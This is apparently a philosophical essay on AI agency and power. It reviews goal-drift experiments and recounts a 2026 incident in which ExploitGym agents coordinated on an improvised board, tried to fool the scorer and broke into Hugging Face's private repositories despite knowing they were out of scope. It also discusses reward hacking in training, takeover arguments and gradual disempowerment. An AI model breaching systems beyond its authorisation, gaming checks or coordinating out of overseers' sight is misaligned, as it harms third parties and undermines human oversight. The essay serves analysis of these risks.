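Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how competing goals affect AI agents over a long run by having four models manage the investments of a fictional firm. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its text, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails from the firm's clients and staff then encouraged a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering the agent to change course. Since every stock served only one of the goals, the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. An agent that put 80 percent of its money into low-emission stocks without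 this pressure and 60 percent with it would score 0.2 for drift.

All four models drifted from their assigned goals. When the prompt only told them to maximize profit, their drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 on a scale that ends at 1. When the assigned goal concerned emissions, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt reduced the drift significantly. The emails most effective at causing drift appealed to the values that developers train into models, for example with the argument that a change of policy would help pension funds. The tendency to be helpful is the closest thing in these experiments to a goal of the model's own, since it came from training and competed with the goal in the prompt.

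In another version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. If emails also encouraged GPT-4o mini to stay with the temporary goal, it usually named that goal when asked what it was pursuing.

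The agent may have drifted here out of a habit of continuing whatever pattern the record contains. It need not have come to value money for its own sake after acquiring it for another purpose, which is a standard worry about AI. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier actions with meaningless sentences, models prone to drift also tended to continue the nonsense. Filling the same space with one repeated token had much less effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

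A follow-up study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), found that all the newer models it tested kept to the profit goal through 30 rounds of pressure with practically no drift, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, much as a new model took over the shop. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued their predecessor's behaviour instead of following the system prompt. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the takeover experiments. Good notes may therefore preserve a purpose when the model changes, but a record of bad behaviour can also lead the new model to continue it.

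Some models recognized the right goal but still failed to serve it. After pursuing a temporary goal for a long time, they invested new money correctly but left the old money where it was, even though their instructions told them to use the whole budget. A supplier who wanted such a model's business would have trouble knowing which goal to appeal to.

One of the experiments comes close to the test of varying the principal's wishes. After the models had spent 15 rounds maximizing profit, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit after the instruction to do so was gone. They may simply have missed the new wording, so this isn't clear evidence of independence. A version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length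 before acting usually did switch. Nobody tried to stop the models that kept seeking profit, so the experiment can't show whether they would have tried to get around an attempt to stop them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a known flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of hidden data. The instructions allowed only that flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded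 four of its private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

The trouble began with tasks that nobody could solve, in some cases because the specified flaw gave no way of reaching the flag. OpenAI states in its technical report that its models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had found another way to work out the flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI did not use one, and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

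They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR concludes that the attack was mostly about understanding the scorer, whereas OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. In both accounts, the agents wanted access to Hugging Face because they thought it would help them pass a test.

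Fortune (2026), published before METR's findings appeared, was right that the AI was completing a task but wrong that it didn't know it was hacking. Models write out their reasoning before they act, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR searched all the transcripts it had and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

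### Where the agents' goals came from

The agents pursued several things at once, and these had different origins:

| What they pursued | Where it came from | What it conflicted with | Did it continue beyond an agent's own task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the test | OpenAI assigned it | Nothing in itself | Unknown, because many agents stopped before finishing |
| Making the scorer accept a false solution | Agents inferred it from how they thought the scoring worked | The rule that only the specified flaw counted | Yes, through shared research |
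| Getting into Hugging Face | Agents adopted it as a means of learning about the scorer | The limits of the task, as some agents acknowledged | Yes, some shared what they found without any clear benefit to their own task |
| Helping other agents | Nobody assigned it, but training probably encouraged it | OpenAI's intention that agents work separately | Yes, some gave up their own chance of passing |

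Helping other agents is the best candidate for a goal the agents had of their own. The agent that started the board wrote up its findings for a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed work involving hundreds of agents. Other agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs but would help the rest learn about the scorer. One agreed to sacrifice its attempt when others urged it to, even though it had a very large budget left, because it reasoned that its own prospects were already near zero.

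OpenAI says it trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and that the habit spread to situations without one. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels and were rewarded for it. The history of the boards fits this explanation. Agents built one in May, OpenAI wiped the messages on July 6, and by July 8 new agents were using another. The new agents couldn't have remembered the old board, so the tendency to build one must have come from the weights or from their situation. The projects on the board, by contrast, lasted only because agents wrote them down. METR found signs that after July 13 a later group rediscovered the board and adopted its predecessors' method for signing messages.

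The copies of the model thus had the shared records and common purpose that a group needs to act as one. They also had rules for assigning work and vetoing plans, though these worked unevenly. One agent allowed forty seconds for objections to a high-stakes proposal, received none, and went ahead. The group depended heavily on a few coordinators. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something external had shut them down, and the attack weakened before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

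For about two days, what happened in parts of Hugging Face's systems depended on these agents' goals, and OpenAI wanted none of this to happen. When one route failed, the agents tried others. By the standard reached earlier, this is evidence that they briefly held some power over another company's property. They seldom tried to control people. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed. If anyone was subject to power in Brey's sense, it was mostly other agents, whom recruiters pressed to go through with experiments that would ruin their chances.

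However, breaking a rule about methods is different from refusing to stop. OpenAI didn't connect the activity with the attack until July 20, so nobody ordered these agents to stop while it was going on. OpenAI later measured how often its models compromised other systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. Because the software changed along with the instructions, the instructions may not explain the whole drop. But a principal who can reduce a behaviour that much by changing the setup has a good deal of control over it, provided she knows the behaviour is there.

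### The objection that such behaviour echoes human text

Models learn from human writing, which includes many characters who scheme, steal or stay loyal to their comrades. A sceptic can say that an agent that appears to pursue a goal is only producing what a person in its position might write, and that researchers often get this result by prompting for it. Prompts do explain part of what experiments find. Arike and colleagues used a forceful prompt that told agents they had a "one and only" goal, and they also cite research in which models schemed covertly after researchers gave them a strong goal.

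Echoing explains goal drift well, since an agent that repeats its own nonsense or a predecessor's bad investments is continuing a text. It may also explain steadiness, because an agent whose record is full of low-emission purchases can keep to its goal by making more of them. It is a weaker explanation of GPT-5.1, which read through GPT-4o mini's long record of drift and still followed the system prompt. The system prompt is also text, so one could call this echoing too. But the term would then cover following an instruction despite thirty bad examples, and would no longer identify what such an agent lacks.

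The messages from July sometimes read like fiction. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning when it found the board. Another told a volunteer to go ahead with an experiment if it accepted "permadeath", a term from video games. Human writing may well explain the tone, and perhaps also how readily agents took on roles such as recruiter and martyr.

It doesn't explain the rest of the incident. The prompts prohibited what the agents did, and nobody had designed the test to tempt them into attacking another company, although impossible tasks and very large budgets had that effect. Even if the agents learned how to break in from fiction, they gained actual access to a server, which they couldn't have done by writing text that merely resembled a break-in. They also observed results and adjusted to them. For example, when an attempt to trigger a restart seemed to have permanently stopped the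 agent that made it, others warned against repeating it and became more careful.

OpenAI's report suggests a better deflationary explanation, based on rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed its clock and was rewarded again. Both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during the training that produced the research model.

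A history like this can explain why agents kept going and looked for forbidden means, without assuming that they cared about anything. But it explains only how they came to have a goal, and as with Dennett's robot, that doesn't settle whose goal it is. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the board as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer. OpenAI concludes that persistence is valuable in a model but "can amplify misalignment", meaning a model's departure from what its developers intended.

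The evidence is weakest for goals that a system would bring to any task. The agents' helpfulness towards one another may be such a goal, but METR had no access to the research model and couldn't test whether this helpfulness would appear in other work. Arike and colleagues mention an earlier study in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to in a prompt. Their own experiments covered only goals given in a prompt.

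## Whether people can lose power to an AI that holds none

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company lost control of part of them. It would have lost that control whether or not the agents count as power holders. Most fears about AI concern similar losses on a far larger scale. If people can suffer such losses to an AI that holds no power, the thresholds of agency may matter less than they seem to.

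### Losses that are nobody's gain

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. He defines domination as illegitimate power over others. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, for example by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world run by a single human dictator would not count as disenfranchisement, because a human would still be making those decisions.

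He rejects the claim that one party's gain in power is always another's loss, because this is true of domination but not of power-to. An AI system that gained power-to could still cause losses, either by acquiring something scarce, such as land, that people then have to do without, or by using its abilities to make the world less hospitable to them.

When people lose power through incapacitation, no one else has to gain it. A drought can destroy a farmer's ability to feed her family without making anyone more powerful. Bales compares a large number of AI systems, each taking a few resources, to a plague of locusts.

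The claim also fails for disenfranchisement, although Bales describes disenfranchisement as AI systems taking over the role of humans. He notes that extinction would probably disenfranchise humanity too, and an asteroid could cause extinction. If people survived but no longer influenced how civilisation developed, something else would have to determine its development. That could be competition among firms, which has no goal of its own.

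### Whether domination needs a master

Domination requires someone subject to power, but philosophers disagree about whether it also requires a power holder. Philosophical republicans believe it does. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that a person is free in a choice to the extent that no one else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. A slave with a kind master may do much as he likes, but only while the master stays kind. To be free, he would need protection that lasted even if the master's preferences changed.

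In this definition, only an individual or an organized group can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, for republicans, a dominator must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires, which is close to List and Pettit's threshold. One reason is that a complaint of domination is made against somebody, and nobody can reasonably resent the weather. Another is that domination would otherwise be everywhere. Any roomful of students could stop a lecture if they all chose to, but List and Pettit say that the students don't dominate the professor, because they aren't organized to act together.

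The definition would also be hard to apply to something without goals, such as a speed bump, because to find out whether people have enough protection from a powerful party, we have to imagine that party wanting something different.

Critics reply that social structures can dominate people too. The nineteenth-century labour republicans, whose view the philosopher Alex Gourevitch has revived, pointed out that if a few people own all the land and tools, someone looking for work has to accept a boss, even though no particular boss forces her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the recent example of warehouses where software assigns the work and cuts the hours of people who fall short of its standards, or dismisses them. The workers usually have no way to contest these decisions.

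Republicans answer that structures make domination possible but dominate only in what Lovett and Pettit call "a derived sense". This is a good answer about the warehouse if the employer can restore a worker's hours by changing a setting, because the employer is then the master. It is less convincing about the jobseeker, whose complaint doesn't depend on which employer she ends up with. Her complaint is serious, but whether to call it domination seems largely a choice of words. Under the structural view, an economy run by software that held no power could dominate people, whereas republicans would say that these people had lost just as much but had no master.

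This disagreement affects what we should say about a kind AI. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligent AI would be our master, and we would be in the position of pets, because it could interfere in our choices whenever it liked. Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that being dominated by such an AI might not be so bad. Sparrow's argument, at least in its republican form, works only if the AI is an agent. If it isn't, republicans have to look for a master among the people who control it, and there may be no such people.

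Sparrow's argument also depends on what the AI's friendliness consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks that a powerful party's self-restraint reduces domination only if it disables that party, as a deep-seated neurosis would. Training that left an AI incapable of wanting to harm people might count as disabling. If training only made the AI reluctant to harm them, people would still be at its mercy, and years of good behaviour might not show whether it was incapable or just reluctant.

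According to *Digital Domination* (2025), Sparks and Jayaram argue that government by algorithm might also reduce domination, partly because officials would no longer have discretion in applying the law. If a fixed rule decides a benefit claim, the claimant no longer has to please a caseworker. But this argument depends on the software having no discretion. A language-model agent told to "treat claimants fairly" would have some, and claimants might then have to please the agent instead. Sparks and Jayaram accept that algorithms could make domination worse.

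Claims that AI could dominate "humanity" raise a further difficulty, because they make a collective the victim. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, assumes that if the domination of a collective matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals in it. Bales describes a future in which people flourish on Earth and keep most of its resources, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Perhaps no individual in this future is dominated, yet humanity has no say in most of what happens. If this lack of say is a loss, then disenfranchisement involves more than the domination of many individuals.

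### Disempowerment that nobody seeks

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that the search for a power holder is beside the point. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system sought power. Economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Such an economy mostly has to produce what people want, because its customers are people spending what they have earned.

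States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have this effect much more widely, as it replaces people in one job after another. A firm or government that kept people in these jobs would risk losing to rivals that didn't, so each replacement could be sensible for whoever made it.

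Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike threatens at least that much, so the government has a strong reason to negotiate. Thirty years later, AI systems do most of the work and taxes on wages provide only 10% of revenue, so strikers can withhold very little. Workers have lost most of their power over the government, but the software that replaced them need not have gained any, since it may do exactly what its owners tell it.

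A remedy in one area can make the problem worse in another. If the state supports people out of taxes on AI profits, they won't go hungry, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs them. Culture could also come to depend less on people. In the past, an ideology that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could also spread ideas, an ideology could survive without human believers, so there would be less to limit the harm it did.

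Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This definition includes incapacitation and disenfranchisement, the two forms of disempowerment that don't require an agent. In their scenario, nobody wants the overall result, even though each AI system could be doing what its owner wants.

Consumers affect prices in a similar way. Lovett and Pettit call them a multitude because they move prices together without a common purpose. People who boycott a company are a team, which shares a will for one occasion, and a corporation is a group agent, whose will lasts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably closest to a team. The AI systems in the gradual scenario could be only a multitude, so people can lose power to AI systems that hold none.

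Kulveit and colleagues think that a great deal of power could pass to AI systems and that some systems might in effect own themselves. But their argument would still work if neither happened.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario leaves out conflict, since every feedback in it makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to go through. He also thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

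In the scenario, companies profiting from automation would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would probably make resistance difficult. The scenario also implies that strikes and protests would lose force over time. Jedlička is probably right that people would fight back, and they would have the best chance early on, while governments and firms still needed them. His objection makes disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't show that disempowerment requires a power holder.

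### What the takeover argument needs

Takeover is a different danger, in which AI systems themselves seize power. The argument for expecting it, as Bales sets it out, has four premises about goals:

1. Developers will build goal-driven AI systems, whether on purpose or by accident.
2. The goals of at least a few such systems will be broadly scoped.
3. People won't control the goals well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing.
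4. The goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.

A goal is broadly scoped if it covers long periods and large scales. A trading system that has to advise on one sale within the next minute has a narrow goal. One that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has a broad goal and could always use more resources. The other premises apply only if the first one holds.

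Bales gives two reasons such a system might want power over people. It could use their labour, and it could stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. Both reasons are strongest for systems in what he calls a Goldilocks zone of capability. Weaker systems couldn't control people, and much stronger ones wouldn't need human workers or have much to fear from human opponents. Even within this zone, a system might do better by trading with people than by using force, which invites retaliation. He considers the case for radical disempowerment speculative. These arguments all concern what a system would have reason to do, so they apply only if the system has goals.

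Of the three thresholds, the first premise requires List and Pettit's. A goal-driven system selects actions *because* they promote a goal, so it must represent its situation, have a goal and act on both. The enactive conditions aren't necessary, because in this argument a system protects itself to reach its goal, whether or not it "gives a damn" about surviving.

Dennett's threshold is not quite enough. As the case of Ella showed, it allows two accounts of a system's goals to be equally good overall and still disagree about a rare occasion, and a takeover would be very rare. A follower of Dennett could correctly answer that the better account also predicts what the system would do if it could lock its owner out, but people need to know what it would do before it has that chance. The intentional stance is therefore better as a source of evidence for the premise than as a statement of what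 the premise means.

Meeting List and Pettit's conditions doesn't make a system dangerous. Their robot that picks up cylinders meets them, but its goal concerns only what is on the table. A takeover would also require broad goals, great ability and access to resources.

The difference between takeover and gradual disempowerment matters most for choosing remedies. If the danger is takeover, making every AI system obey its owner would help a great deal, although a few people could still use obedient systems to seize power. But Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening human control over institutions.

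Gradual disempowerment could also make a takeover easier. When a government replaces its soldiers and clerks with software, it removes people who might have refused an order. This reduces citizens' power even if the software is perfectly obedient. If the software later stops obeying, fewer people will be able to stop it.

### Who has to answer for it

When people control an AI system, calling the system the power holder may understate their responsibility. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems through which someone exercises power by shaping what others know, have or can do. When a lender's software disables a car because the driver has missed a payment, the lender has power over the driver. In Lazar's view, the people who design or deploy a system hold the power as long as they have effective control of it.

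His best example of hidden power concerns the phone apps that recorded people's contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google and Apple decided how these apps could use Bluetooth on their phones, and they chose a design that protected privacy but could not support contact tracing by health workers. Whether or not this was the right balance, anyone who attributed the result to "the app" would have missed that two companies had made the decision instead of public health authorities.

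But Lazar doesn't think people always hold the power. He thinks a system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control effectively. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases. This is doubtful as a general verdict, because he also describes OpenAI as using its models to govern users, by making the models refuse certain requests. The company holds the power when it has chosen what the model refuses, but the model may hold some too when its own priorities settle something the company left open, even though the company could overrule it. Loyal tax inspectors have power over taxpayers while under their superiors' control, so effective control by someone else can't be enough to rule out power.

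A person can hold power without being answerable for its use. A five-year-old king has power if his court obeys his every whim, but we would blame the adults who carry out his orders, not him. People can also be answerable for power they don't hold. Lovett and Pettit give the example of Northerners in the United States who enforced the law on returning escaped slaves. The masters held the power, but these Northerners helped to maintain it and shared the responsibility.

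An AI system could be in the position of the child king. Lazar says that exercising power requires a quite different kind of agency from being a moral agent, which can deserve blame. So if the shop's agent held power over a supplier when it lied to him, it doesn't follow that the agent deserves the blame. The owner gave it access to her money and checked on it once a week, and the developer trained it and sold it for this kind of work. Each is answerable for what they did and could have foreseen, and the agent's power doesn't reduce their responsibility. A company that says "the AI did it" wrongly assumes that one party can be more responsible only if another is less so.

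Calling the AI a tool can also serve as an excuse. The owner could say that the lie was a malfunction she had no reason to expect, like a faulty brake. In either case, the useful questions are what she authorized, what she knew about the agent and whether she could have stopped it.

People subject to power usually want more than someone to blame. According to Lazar, those who govern others should let them find out the reasons for a decision and contest it, and should themselves be subject to review and dismissal. This requires somebody who can change what the system does. If the shop's owner has lost control of her agent, the supplier can still sue her over the lie and perhaps recover his money. But she can't promise that the agent won't lie to him again.
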